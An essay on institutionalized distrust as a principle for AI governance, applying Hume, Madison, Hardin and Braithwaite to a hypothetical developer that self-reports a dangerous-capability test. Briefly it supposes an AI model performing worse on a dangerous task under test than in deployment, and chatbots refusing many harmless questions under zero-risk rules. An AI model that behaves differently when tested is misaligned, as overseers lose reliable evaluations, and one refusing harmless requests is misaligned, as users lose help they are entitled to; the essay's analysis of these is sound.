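# Institutionalized distrust as a design principle for AI governance

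## What it means to build distrust into an institution

Institutionalized distrust is the practice of designing rules and public bodies on the assumption that the people who hold power in them may be self-interested or incompetent, whatever anyone thinks of them personally. Examples include elections at fixed intervals and the rule that someone other than the treasurer audits a club's accounts. Writers on democracy gave this old practice its name in the 1990s, among them the criminologist John Braithwaite and the sociologist Sztompka (1997), in *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*. The legal scholar Laux (2023) then applied it to AI in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, by Laux's own account for the first time.

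A hypothetical case shows why anyone would want to build distrust into an institution. Suppose a law requires every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) to test each new model for a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and to report the result before release. The developer runs the test itself. It can start selling the model the same week if it reports a pass, but loses months while competitors sell theirs if it reports a fail. The developer would therefore profit from reporting a pass whether or not the model passed. It may be entirely honest, but people outside the company cannot tell, so the law has to work whether or not it is.

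### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The political theorist Russell Hardin defined trust as "encapsulated interest", a definition that fits the case well because it depends on what people have reason to do. One person trusts another on some matter when the first thinks the second has an interest in taking the first one's interests seriously. The second person usually has that interest because they value "the continuation of our relationship", according to a passage from Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. Trust in this sense always concerns a particular task. A customer might trust the developer to keep payment details safe, since a leak would drive customers away, but not to report a failed test, since nobody outside would learn of the failure. *Finding Trust in Government* quotes Hardin's conclusion from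 this definition that most citizens of large modern societies cannot trust their government at all.

Reliance requires less than trust. To rely on something is to plan as if it will happen, as people do when they count on an alarm clock to ring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some further element, but they disagree about what it is. Annette Baier located it in the possible reaction to failure, since people can feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise but only disappointed when an alarm clock breaks.

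Hardin's critics doubt that encapsulated interest captures the difference. The encyclopedia gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He values the relationship and looks after most of their interests, so he is trustworthy by Hardin's definition, though the women would disagree if they knew his motive. On this view, Hardin has described only reliability. Another critic, Lawrence Becker, held that Hardin's kind of trust comes down to knowledge and power, though Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, thinks Becker oversimplifies.

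The objection about reliability is only a limited problem for the regulation of companies, because a citizen who wants a true test result can be content with a reliable one and need not ask whether the developer cares. But the employer's case exposes an important gap. He can safely neglect one of the women's interests because they do not know that he neglects it. Similarly, a developer that values its customers and its standing with the regulator has reason to protect the interests they can see it protecting. Those motives give it no reason to report a failed test truthfully unless somebody can find out that it failed.

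Trust is an attitude toward someone, while trustworthiness is a quality of that person. One often exists without the other. For example, the public may distrust an honest developer and believe a dishonest one. The introduction to *Whom Can We Trust?*, a volume from the Russell Sage Foundation's long research programme on trust, describes the shift from studying trust to studying trustworthiness as one of the programme's main innovations. People do not benefit from trusting those who do not deserve it. They also do not always need trust to cooperate, because laws, contracts and courts can lead them to do so. Cook, Hardin and Levi even argue in *Cooperation Without Trust?* that a society can function well without trust.

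Distrust is more than a lack of trust. In *Trust and Distrust*, D'Cruz points out that the two attitudes exclude each other, but a person can hold neither. For example, D'Cruz neither trusts nor distrusts some colleagues with financial planning. Distrust also differs from non-reliance. The philosopher Katherine Hawley does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne, but it would be offensive to say that she distrusts them for that reason, because they never committed to buying any. On Hawley's account, to distrust people is to believe that they have a commitment but not rely on them to meet it.

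### Distrust as an attitude and as an arrangement

Hawley's definition poses a difficulty for anyone who designs checks. The developer in the example has a commitment to report truthfully, because the law requires it. A regulator that orders a second test declines to rely on that commitment, and the question is whether it therefore distrusts the developer. The answer matters to the developer's staff because, as D'Cruz notes, calling someone untrustworthy impugns their character.

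Banks have long faced this question. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* lists double signatures among a bank's checks and balances, along with dual control of assets and the separation of duties. The FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), part of the manual that American bank examiners use, explains that when two people take part in a transaction, the work of one verifies the accuracy of the other's, and fraud becomes less likely. In a leaflet for business customers, Citibank (2018) argues that even a firm with full confidence in its team needs a second approval, because diligent employees make mistakes and professional fraudsters deceive honest ones. Citibank was promoting its own service, but the argument is sound.

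A bank can therefore require two signatures without suspecting either signatory. The manager may trust both of them in Hardin's sense and still keep the rule, because it also covers their successors and the days when the two of them are tired. The rule doesn't imply suspicion of anyone as long as it applies to everyone who holds the post. If the manager required a countersignature from only one clerk, that clerk would be right to take it personally.

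Bertsou (2019), in *Rethinking political distrust*, makes the same distinction for whole political systems. Liberal distrust is the tradition, running from Locke to Madison, that uses safeguards to limit officials because they may abuse their power. Citizen distrust is a negative attitude that people hold towards their government or its institutions, and is the kind that surveys measure. Bertsou objects to treating the presence of controls as a sign of distrust, and argues that citizens come to distrust a government when its controls are missing or do not work. If people remain distrustful with controls in place, either they find the officials and their results untrustworthy or they find the controls inadequate, which Bertsou thinks is worse.

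The distinction is not sharp, however. Trusting someone means leaving them some discretion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that beyond a certain threshold, monitoring someone more closely means trusting them less. Warren's *Introduction* to a book on democracy and trust likewise describes liberal reforms as checks on the discretion that trust gives to authorities. So a control does replace trust where it applies. If an outside body reruns the capability test, nobody has to trust the developer's figure. But not needing to trust the developer on one point is different from suspecting it, and the regulator still has to trust the developer on many other points, such as whether the model it handed over for testing is the one it intends to sell.

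### The usual devices

Sztompka names at least twelve democratic principles that embody distrust, from periodic elections to judicial review. Laux condenses them into six for the people who oversee AI: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, accountability before courts and appeal bodies, and transparency. The table lists the devices most common in practice and applies each to the capability test. Neither list includes whistleblower protection, but it belongs with the others because it is based on the assumption that superiors may want to hide what their staff know.

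| Device | What it guards against | In the capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Separated powers | An institution that extends its remit, monopolises decisions and abuses its power | The company that sells the model does not decide whether the result permits release |
| Fixed terms and rotation | Capture: an overseer's coming to serve those it oversees | The auditor hands over to another after a set number of years |
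| Collective decision | One corrupt or careless person deciding alone | Several examiners must sign the result |
| Audit | False or mistaken accounts that people give of their own conduct | An outside body reruns the test |
| Publicity | Misconduct that lasts because nobody can see it | The developer publishes its method and its scores |
| Appeal | A wrong decision that stands because only its maker can revise it | The developer, or someone whom the model harms, can challenge the ruling |
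| Whistleblower protection | Superiors who silence the people who know | An engineer who saw failed runs can tell the regulator and keep the job |

Publicity, which Jeremy Bentham made central to his political theory, depends on having an audience. *Vigilance and Confidence* (2017) interprets Bentham as holding that trust and distrust of authorities go together. According to *Whom Can We Trust?*, wary citizens keep officials responsive only where institutions are transparent enough for citizens to monitor them usefully. Most readers could not do this with a table of raw test scores. Laux accordingly asks for information that laypeople can understand.

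Laux expects all six principles, so far as each applies, to help where overseers have the wrong incentives, but is much less sure that they help where overseers lack skill. Rotation may even do harm, because a new auditor has to learn work that the old one had mastered. The number of overseers also matters. Braithwaite explains the jury of twelve as a precaution against corruptible jurors. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, would require at least two people to confirm an action or decision based on an AI system's remote biometric identification of a person, but Laux observes that it gives no reason for the number. Two people can block each other's fraud and catch each other's slips, but they are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgments, so Laux would add a third. The number of people a rule requires should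 therefore depend on which failure it is meant to prevent.

### Two programmes for AI

Much of the official interest in trust comes from wanting people to adopt AI. The Commission's proposal aimed to create trust in AI among citizens. The reasoning, as Laux explains it, is that people who trust a technology are more likely to use it, and that wide use brings the economic and social benefits its promoters expect. In this approach, a lack of trust is an obstacle that regulation helps to remove. Institutionalized distrust starts from the possibility that developers will cut corners and systems will fail, rather than from public opinion, and requires checks that would still work in those cases.

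In practice, designing for trust and designing for distrust can require many of the same measures. Nobody can create trust on command, as Laux points out, so a government that wants people to trust AI does best to make AI trustworthy and show people that it is. Audits, published results and competent human oversight serve that purpose, and a distrustful designer would ask for them too. *Trust in Institutions and Governance* (2020), a handbook chapter, recommends policies that both make institutions more trustworthy and signal this reliably to the public. Braithwaite and Sztompka go further and claim that checks themselves create trust.

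The goals of adoption and effective checks diverge when people's trust in a system doesn't match its trustworthiness. Laux cites an experiment by Naomi Aoki in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was in the loop, meaning that a person took part in its decisions. Announcing this takes little effort, and it raises trust even if the human never catches an error. That is a success of sorts for someone who wants adoption, but a loss for someone who wants checks, since people now rely on a safeguard that is not there.

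The capability test can produce the opposite case. Suppose an outside body reruns the test, finds a fail where the developer had reported a pass, and publishes the finding. The check has worked, but trust in AI will probably fall. A ministry that measures its success by public confidence has a reason to keep such findings quiet, or to prefer auditors who seldom make them. If surveys show that most people already trust AI companies, the first of the two programmes has little left to do, while the second carries on as before, because public trust is poor evidence that the test reports are true.

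Advocates of checks still have to take public distrust seriously. Bertsou warns that it makes it harder for governments to enact policies, and harder to repair the safeguards whose failure caused the distrust. *Whom Can We Trust?*, which favours institutionalized distrust, also distinguishes healthy scepticism from deep and widespread distrust that can wreck institutions.

### Developers, systems and overseers

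So far in the example, only the developer is a cause for concern. It may report a false pass, choose a test so easy that any model would pass it, or test badly. An outside audit addresses all of these problems to some degree.

Philosophers write about trust in robots, but most would say the idea is coherent only so far as it resembles trust between people. Someone who follows Baier or Hawley may conclude that people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on an alarm clock. The designer of a check doesn't need to settle this question and can simply presume that an AI system may behave differently under test than in use, for whatever reason. If a model does worse on a dangerous task in the laboratory than it later does for customers, a scrupulous developer will wrongly report a pass in good faith. Checks on the developer's honesty would not catch this error, so other measures are needed,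 such as tests under varied conditions and monitoring after release.

Laux's article is mainly about the people who do the checking. It separates overseers who take part in a decision, such as a doctor weighing an AI system's diagnosis, from those who review decisions afterwards, such as auditors. Either kind may lack the competence for the task. People tend to defer to a machine's output (automation bias) or to reject it even when it is more accurate than they are. Boredom or money may also give either kind the wrong incentives. For example, an auditor whom the developer selects and pays wants to be hired again, and so benefits from passing the system much as the developer does.

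Laux proposes several oversight bodies of comparable technical skill, so that each can check the others, and suggests that a market in oversight could supply them. This would help if the bodies competed on competence. But if developers choose which body oversees them, the bodies may compete on leniency instead. In the example, the auditor's signature on the passing result would then add little assurance beyond the developer's own signature.

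## The argument from Hume and Madison to Hardin

An auditor who hopes for the developer's next contract must act against its own interest to protect the public. Writers on constitutions faced this problem long before it arose in AI. The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), reported a maxim of political writers that in designing a government "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim except private interest. The reasoning is that a constitution gives people no security if it protects them only while their rulers mean well. Hume accepted this knave assumption but admitted that it is "false in fact".

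Hume thought a maxim could be false of people and still be right for politics, because people behave worse in groups. Concern for their honour restrains most individuals, but members of a party can count on its approval for whatever serves the party, and they soon learn to despise their opponents' complaints. Assemblies also decide by majority, so a self-interested majority is enough to make the whole body act as though no member cared about the public.

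Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better than One?*, restate the point about honour in economic terms. Someone who cheats a trading partner bears all the reputational damage, because the partner knows who did it. If someone in a large party of n members cheats, the damage spreads across the whole party, and the cheat bears only about 1/n of it.

Hume was writing about parliaments, but the mechanism works in any group with a common interest, including a company. An engineer who would never lie to a neighbour might call a borderline test result a pass if colleagues' bonuses depend on the release. The colleagues would be grateful, and if the story came out, newspapers would blame the company rather than the engineer. Requiring named people to sign the result would restore some of the individual's stake in it.

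Later writers defended the maxim on other grounds. In The Freeman's *Is Every Man a Knave?*, the economist Erik Matson draws on Friedrich Hayek's idea that politics selects for knaves, because unscrupulous people are more willing to do what it takes to win. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued instead that a few acts of knavery at the top can do so much damage that the rules should guard against the worst rulers, even if this hampers the best. Their argument is the easiest of these to apply to AI companies because it doesn't depend on how common knaves are, so nobody has to show that developers are worse than other people.

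The House of Commons controlled the money, so it could have taken every power from the Crown by attaching conditions to each grant. Hume thought it held back because the Crown had well-paid offices to give away, and individual members did better by siding with the Crown than by enlarging the power of their own house. Opponents called this corruption, but Hume replied that some degree of it was inseparable from the constitution. Farrant and Paganelli conclude that Hume relied on knavery alone to check knavery. This is slightly overstated, because Hume wrote that the Crown prevails "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house". Even the classic statement of the knave assumption therefore relies on some people being honest.

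### Madison's design

James Madison (1788) turned the maxim into a plan in *The Federalist 51*, which defended the proposed constitution of the United States. He had to explain what would keep the legislature, the executive and the courts within their limits, and he thought external provisions were inadequate. His solution was to give the people in each branch both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who defends the Senate's powers out of vanity still protects the public from an overreaching president.

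The motive works only if the branches are independent of each other. Madison therefore wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. He also wanted them not to depend on the other branches for their pay, because otherwise their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays lacks both kinds of independence.

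Madison allowed an exception for judges, whom another branch may appoint. Their work needs special qualifications, so the best method of appointment is the one that finds qualified people. Permanent tenure, he argued, soon ends any feeling of dependence on whoever appointed them. The exception suits AI testing, where the skills are scarce. But permanent tenure conflicts with the practice of rotating auditors to prevent capture, because a tenured examiner would spend decades examining the same firms.

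Federalist No. 51 argues that people would need no government if they were angels, and no controls on government if angels governed them. Since neither is the case, a constitution must first enable the government to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. For AI, this means that a regulator needs enough power to compel a second capability test, and that somebody must be able to overrule the regulator. Madison regarded dependence on the people as the primary control on government and called the other controls "auxiliary precautions".

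A week later, in *Federalist, no. 55*, Madison argued that distrust should have limits. Critics feared that a House of Representatives with only sixty-five members would be easy to corrupt. Madison answered that the Congress that ran the Revolutionary War was smaller, met in secret and had sole charge of foreign relations, yet had not betrayed the country. He wrote that people are bad enough to need watching but also have qualities that deserve some confidence, and that republican government depends on those qualities more than any other form does. If people were as bad as the critics said, he argued, only despotism could restrain them.

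Madison was therefore willing to count evidence of good conduct in favour of those in power, which Hume's maxim, taken literally, does not allow.

### Hardin's premises

Hardin (2002), in *Liberal distrust*, traces both political and economic liberalism back to distrust. He finds the connection clearer in economics. Early liberals objected to a state that interfered in trade, typically to secure advantages for some people by restricting the opportunities of others. According to Hardin, hostility to this interference gave the American constitution its form, and its principal purpose was to restrict government. His case for distrust runs as follows:

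1. Officials have incentives to favour themselves and their allies.
2. Citizens cannot know enough about officials to justify trusting them.
3. Misplaced trust in government can be disastrous, while the cost of unnecessary distrust is limited.
4. Therefore distrust is the right working hypothesis about government.

Premise 1 is milder than Hume's maxim, because an official may have an incentive but resist it. The conclusion is also mild, because people can design institutions around a working hypothesis without accusing anyone. This conclusion is compatible with Bertsou's reply that controls can give citizens grounds for trust.

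Critics have concentrated on premise 2, which follows from Hardin's definition of trust as encapsulated interest, since few citizens know what any official has reason to do. *Finding Trust in Government* rejects the definition. Someone waiting in a café for a friend not only predicts that the friend will come but also thinks the friend ought to, and presumes that they will unless there is some reason for doubt. Citizens can take the same attitude towards officials whose interests they cannot calculate. *Trust without knowledge?* (Möllering 2013), a reply to a later article by Hardin, likewise grants that trust in government may be overrated but argues that calling such trust impossible or unnecessary is an overstatement.

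These critics are probably right that citizens can trust a government, but that doesn't make it safe to do so. A member of the public may sincerely expect a developer to report a failed test because it ought to, and still not know whether it did.

Premise 2 has a different weakness. Ignorance alone does not justify distrust, since a person can also neither trust nor distrust someone. Hardin needs premise 3, the claim that one mistake is far worse than the other, to get from ignorance to distrust.

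Hardin limits this claim to government. Between individuals, he thinks, misplaced distrust usually does more harm than misplaced trust. Someone who refuses to deal with any new acquaintance loses all the friendships and bargains that would have followed and never finds out which of the strangers were honest, while someone who lends a new acquaintance a small sum and is not repaid loses only the money and learns something. The argument therefore applies to those who can do great harm, and does not support a general suspicion of other people.

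### What each mistake costs

Farrant and Paganelli set out the four possible combinations of rules and people, which the table adapts.

| | If people are knaves | If people are honest |
|---|---|---|
| Rules designed for knaves | Nobody is worse off for the assumption | The rules are unnecessary, or cost some efficiency |
| Rules designed for honest people | Large losses | The best possible outcome |

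Someone who cares only about avoiding the worst outcome in the table will always choose rules for knaves. That choice is premature because the table doesn't show how large the losses are or how likely each column is. A simple formula accounts for both.

Let p be the chance that the developer in the running example is honest about its capability test, and L the average loss to society if it is not. Without any check, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. Now suppose that an outside body reruns the test. This costs c and stops a share d of the violations, so it saves d(1 − p)L on average. The check pays when

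c < d(1 − p)L.

Suppose the developer is 95% likely to be honest, a dishonest developer would cause a loss of 1000, and the second test costs 10 and stops 60% of violations. The test then saves 0.6 × 0.05 × 1000 = 30 on average, three times its cost.

A check on a company that is almost certainly honest can still be worth paying for. Suppose that 95 of 100 developers are honest and five are not, and that without checks the five cause losses of 5000. Retesting the models of all 100 costs 1000 and prevents losses of 3000, for a net saving of 2000. The retests find nothing wrong in 95 cases, but the regulator cannot skip those cases because it cannot tell in advance which five developers to test.

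With the same numbers, the check is no longer worthwhile for a citizen only when the developer's chance of being honest exceeds about 98.3%. A close colleague of the people who ran the test might be that confident, but a newspaper reader could not be. Premises 2 and 3 work together here, because the potential loss sets a high standard of proof for trust and most citizens lack the evidence to meet it. Madison tried to meet such a standard by appealing to the record of the wartime Congress.

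If L falls below about 333, the check costs more than it saves. Hardin can therefore recommend distrust of governments and trust among acquaintances without contradiction, because an acquaintance can seldom do much damage. By the same reasoning, outside auditors should not test every feature of every chatbot, because some failures, such as recommending a bad restaurant, do little harm.

The quality of the check matters as much as the size of the danger. If the auditor depends on the developer and therefore stops only 20% of violations, the saving falls to 10, which only just covers the cost. An even more compliant auditor would cost more than it saved.

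Taken literally, Hume's maxim leads to a very different answer. Supposing that the developer is certainly a knave means setting p at zero, which makes the second test worth up to 600. A designer who reasoned this way might spend 500 on a check that saves 30 on average. The maxim is useful for deciding which kinds of misconduct a design should be able to withstand, but it is a poor guide to how much to spend on each.

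These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain, especially for L. Averages may also understate the case for checks when a loss would be irreversible, as with a pandemic that someone started with a model's help. However, the formula treats p as fixed, whereas some critics believe that designing institutions for knaves turns people into knaves.

### From governments to companies

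Hardin wanted to protect commerce from the state, so applying his case to companies takes some argument. Madison offers a start, since he wrote that the policy of using rival interests to make up for missing virtue runs through all human affairs, "private as well as public". Premise 1 carries over, since the developer in the example gains months of sales from a false pass. Premise 2 may be even stronger for companies, because legislatures hold most of their debates in public, while a developer runs its tests on its own computers and can treat the results as trade secrets.

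Premise 3 is harder to transfer, because people can leave a company more easily than a government. A customer who dislikes one AI model can cancel the subscription and buy another, while a citizen who dislikes the tax office would have to emigrate. Being able to switch protects customers against poor service, but not someone who falls ill because a stranger used a model to make a biological weapon. That victim may never have been a customer of any AI company.

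Exit can also weaken checks, because a company, unlike a legislature, can threaten to move its work to a place with weaker rules. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, note that industry figures already warn of such moves, citing the cost of compliance. If the threat is credible, a check in one country stops fewer violations than its designers expect.

Zhang (2025) argues in *Nirvana AI Governance* that under enough market pressure, AI companies will keep improving their models and reducing the risks without state intervention. Zhang thinks self-regulation works best when users can see the improvement and the public wants it. That condition is sensible, and it is a reason not to rely on the market for the capability test. Users can see whether a model writes good code, but not whether its developer concealed a failed test for weapons knowledge. Competition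 also tempts developers to conceal such failures.

Zhang mainly criticizes what the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana" approach, in which people compare an imperfect market with an ideal government and conclude that the government should step in. They should compare the market with a real government, which may lack technical expertise, collect poor information and react slowly. A developer's own engineers will usually understand its model better than an inspector does, and an inspector who cannot tell a good test from a bad one will stop few violations.

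Hadfield and Clark, in *Regulatory Markets*, accept that legislatures and regulators have trouble turning legal requirements into technical ones, which they call a technical deficit. But they see a democratic deficit if industry writes the standards, because technical standards involve choices about values that accountable public bodies should make. They propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of them. The proposal addresses expertise more directly than motive. A private regulator paid by developers has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor paid by the company it audits, unless the government is ready to withdraw licences from lenient regulators.

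The greater expertise of a developer's staff is therefore a reason for a regulator to rely on them for some of the work, but not to take their word for the result. A patient knows less than the surgeon but still benefits if a second surgeon reviews the operation.

### A regulator with interests of its own

Hardin's argument applies to the regulator at least as well as to the developer, because regulators are officials who can also favour themselves and their allies. Farrant and Paganelli describe a long disagreement about this between two economists, Buchanan and Richard Musgrave. Musgrave treated people in markets as self-interested and people in government as public-spirited, so that government could correct the failures of markets. Buchanan replied that the same people work in both places, and that anyone who assumes self-interest in one should assume it in the other. An advocate of AI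 regulation who distrusts companies but trusts ministries is making Musgrave's assumption.

Governments have used their power over AI companies in ways that courts had to examine. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk after the two failed to agree on terms of use, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. In August a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*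 (2026).

In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The judges split two to one. The Pentagon had used two legal designations, and the appeals court ruled on one and the California judge on the other, according to Press Rundown.

The courts disagreed, so whether the Pentagon abused its power is unresolved. But the case shows that a government can be both an AI company's customer and its overseer, which gives it interests in the company's conduct beyond public safety. A safety regulator under the same government could come under pressure to serve those interests, so it would be a mistake to give it powers that no court could review.

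Regulators can also end up serving the industry they regulate. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, warns that attempts to regulate AI risk could lead to capture through a coalition of "bootleggers and Baptists". The phrase comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the bans removed their legal competitors. In AI, the Baptists might be sincere safety advocates, and the bootlegger might be a large developer that supports a mandatory test because it can easily afford the test and a small rival cannot. Hardin's early liberals opposed this kind of state interference, in which a rule gives some traders an advantage by restricting others.

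Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are just as worried about capture but suspect a different alliance, in which large AI companies and governments bring it about together. They find that the most common justifications include appeals to the national interest and the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Developers can thus gain from capture whether rules are weak or strict. To tell which has happened, a critic has to look at who gains from each rule, not just count the rules. The claim about innovation may still be true, even when it is convenient for those who make it.

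The calculation changes if the regulator might be corrupt. Suppose there is a one in five chance that it is, and that a corrupt regulator lets every violation through. The second test then saves 24 on average instead of 30, still well above its cost of 10. But suppose a corrupt regulator also uses its power to punish developers it dislikes, doing 70 in harm to society. This adds an expected loss of 14, which reduces the test's benefit to 10, the same as its cost. The test is then no longer worthwhile, because nobody oversees the regulator.

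One response is to abolish the test, which someone with Hardin's aims might prefer. Another is to apply the formula to the regulator. If a right of appeal costs 2 and prevents half of the punitive decisions, it saves 7, which makes the whole arrangement worth having again.

This also helps with an old objection to the knave assumption, that rules are worthless if the people who write and enforce them are knaves too. Farrant and Paganelli raise it against Buchanan, whose constitutional limits on self-interested politicians seem to need disinterested people to draft and uphold them. A chain of checks would need such a person at the top, but Madison arranged his checks in a circle, in which each branch watches the others and is open to challenge itself. The circle does not have to catch everything, so a designer can stop adding checks when the next one would do more harm than good.

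Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises, and propose checks and balances among all four. This is attractive where human overseers lack expertise. But Madison's checks depend on officials who care about their own office's standing. Nobody has shown that an AI system has a comparable motive to resist the company that trained it, and most people would find such a motive alarming.

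### When a check stops good work

Hardin's third premise puts a limit on the harm distrust does, but he concedes that in the United States distrust has blocked good action by government as well as bad. Checks on companies can have the same effect. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recall the dispute over the "drug lag". After 1962, American law required stricter review of new medicines for safety and efficacy, and critics repeatedly claimed that the delay deprived patients of beneficial treatments. Patients harmed by a bad drug are easier to identify than those who would have recovered with a good one, so a regulator has more reason to fear approving too much than approving too little.

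Zhang gives the example of China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which list many kinds of illegal content. Zhang reads them as demanding zero risk. A company held to that standard will make its chatbot refuse a great many harmless questions, and its users suffer for it.

The formula above leaves out this danger because it rests on the assumption that the second test never fails a safe model. Suppose the test wrongly fails one honest developer in ten, and each wrongful delay loses society 250 in benefits that arrive late or never. Since 95% of developers are honest, the average loss is 0.95 × 0.1 × 250, or about 24. This exceeds the test's earlier net benefit of 20, so the test now does more harm than good, even though developers are no more honest and the potential disaster is no smaller than before.

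The result depends on what the regulator does when a model fails the test. If a failure blocks the release, every false alarm causes the full loss of 250. If it leads to a third test within a few days, false alarms do much less harm, and most of the protection against a dishonest developer remains. False alarms would do even less harm if the regulator published the result without blocking the release, but publication would stop a dangerous model only if customers, insurers or courts acted on it. Hardin's asymmetry therefore supports a power to inspect more readily than a power to forbid, which is justified only if the potential loss is very large or the test seldom fails a safe model.

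## Braithwaite and Sztompka on distrust as a support for trust

The calculations based on Hardin's premises treated the developer's honesty as fixed, but it may depend on how the regulator behaves. In those calculations, society's expected loss was 50 without a second test and 30 with it, including the test's cost. Suppose the test offends developers, and some who used to report truthfully out of pride begin to report whatever they can get away with. If the chance of honesty drops from 95% to 90%, the expected loss with the test rises to 50, as high as it originally was without the test. Economists use the term crowding out for cases where controls or incentives weaken a person's own willingness to act well.

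Braithwaite (1998), in *Institutionalizing Distrust, Enculturating Trust*, proposes building distrust deep into institutions so that people can trust one another as much as possible in daily life. Distrust can spoil friendships and workplaces, but the more people trust each other, the more chances they have to betray each other. Institutional distrust is meant to protect against betrayal without souring these relationships.

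For example, an inspector might ask the developer's head of testing why a score changed overnight. If the law provided for no second test, the inspector would have to judge from the answer alone whether the head of testing was lying, and would have good reason to be suspicious. If an outside body will rerun the test anyway, the inspector can accept the explanation and lose little if it is false. The two can then talk frankly about what went wrong.

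Without such institutions, people tend to act on their distrust in private life. Freik (2002), in *Доверие*, a Russian summary of Sztompka's 1999 book on trust, lists what Sztompka thinks people do when trust breaks down: they bribe doctors and officials, buy guns and alarms, insist on formal contracts for everything, withdraw into their own family or ethnic group, and long for a strong leader to restore order. These habits give individuals a sense of security but can harm society.

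### Up and down the regulatory pyramid

Braithwaite's regulatory pyramid sets out how a regulator should treat the companies it oversees. The regulator starts at the base with discussion and persuasion, presuming that the company wants to comply. If the company abuses that trust, the regulator moves up to deterrent penalties. If those fail too, it takes away the company's ability to do harm, for instance by withdrawing its licence. The scheme is a pyramid because the regulator should be able to settle most cases at the base.

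Suppose the model fails the second capability test after the developer had reported a pass. The regulator shows the developer both results and asks for an explanation. The developer's staff find that they tested an earlier version of the model by mistake. They correct the report, delay the release and add a step to confirm the version. Nobody pays a fine, and the regulator has learned of a weakness that other developers may share.

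A different developer might dispute the result without evidence and release the model anyway. The regulator would then fine it and order it to withdraw the model. A fine works on a company that cheated for profit, but not on one too disorganized to comply, and a fine large enough to deter may bankrupt the company instead. In those cases the regulator can suspend the developer's right to release new models, or bar the executive who signed the false report from holding such a post again. If the developer then replaces its management and cooperates, the regulator should return to persuasion, because companies would have little reason to cooperate if doing so did not lead to milder treatment.

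One argument for starting at the base is that trust may improve compliance. In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1994) found that Australian nursing homes complied better after inspections in which managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. The penalties higher up still matter, because a developer that knows about them has reason to take a polite request seriously. Braithwaite (2018) gives deterrence a similar supporting role in crime prevention. He argues that the evidence that it reduces crime is thin, but that it can motivate people to take part in programmes that work better.

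Hardin therefore recommends starting from distrust of officials, while Braithwaite recommends that a regulator usually start by trusting the company. They differ partly because they have different relationships in mind. Hardin is writing about citizens who know almost nothing about the officials who govern them. A regulator of frontier AI deals with the same few developers year after year, and each of them has reason to value the relationship. These conditions come close to meeting Hardin's own definition of trust.

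The pyramid has a serious weakness when applied to AI. A regulator can respond to an abuse of trust only after discovering it, and a warning is of little use if the first abuse has already helped someone start a pandemic. The second test should therefore be routine for every developer, rather than a punishment for those the regulator suspects. The regulator can still show trust in how it interprets a failed result. It can also hold back the model while it listens to the developer's explanation, at least where the possible harm is very large.

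Moving down the pyramid is risky too, because good conduct under supervision may not last without it. Simpson (2024), in *Trust and the Rule of Law*, describes a person who drops everything whenever they pass a shop that sells cinnamon buns. If this person keeps a promise only because their route happened to avoid the shop, they are hardly trustworthy. Trustworthy people would keep their commitments in a wide range of circumstances, and others can see this only when they keep a commitment despite having something to gain by breaking it. A developer that expects a second test has little to gain from a false report, so its truthful reports are weak evidence of how it would behave if it expected no second test.

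Suppose, in the running example, that dishonest developers cheat at every opportunity and that the second test catches 60% of their false reports. After one clean result, the chance that a developer is honest rises from 95% to about 97.9%. After two, it is about 99.2%, which is above the 98.3% threshold where the test is no longer worth running. But if dishonest developers behave well for as long as they expect a second test, the regulator learns nothing from clean results, and the chance stays at 95%. Dropping the test after two good years would then let those developers cheat without facing it. A clean record is therefore a better reason to treat a developer gently than to stop testing its models.

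### Who guards the guardians?

The pyramid leaves officials a lot of discretion, because they have to decide whether a false report was a mistake or a lie. An official who has spent years in friendly talks with a company may keep judging its false reports to be mistakes, which is a well-known way for regulators to be captured.

A chain of supervisors above the official would still leave nobody to watch the one at the top. Braithwaite and Makkai contrast this hierarchical model with a communitarian one, in which guardians answer to one another. For AI, the developer's engineers, rival companies, university researchers and the courts could all challenge the regulator, while the regulator and the courts could challenge them. This resembles Madison's circle of checks but includes people outside government. It can fail if everyone assumes that someone else is watching, or if the people with the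 best information, such as the engineers, have the most to lose by speaking up.

Having many people make a decision also protects it against bribery, which is how Braithwaite explains the jury. If a briber has a one in ten chance of success with any juror, for example, the chance of buying all twelve is one in a trillion. But where the verdict has to be unanimous, a single juror can block it, and the briber has a 72% chance of buying at least one.

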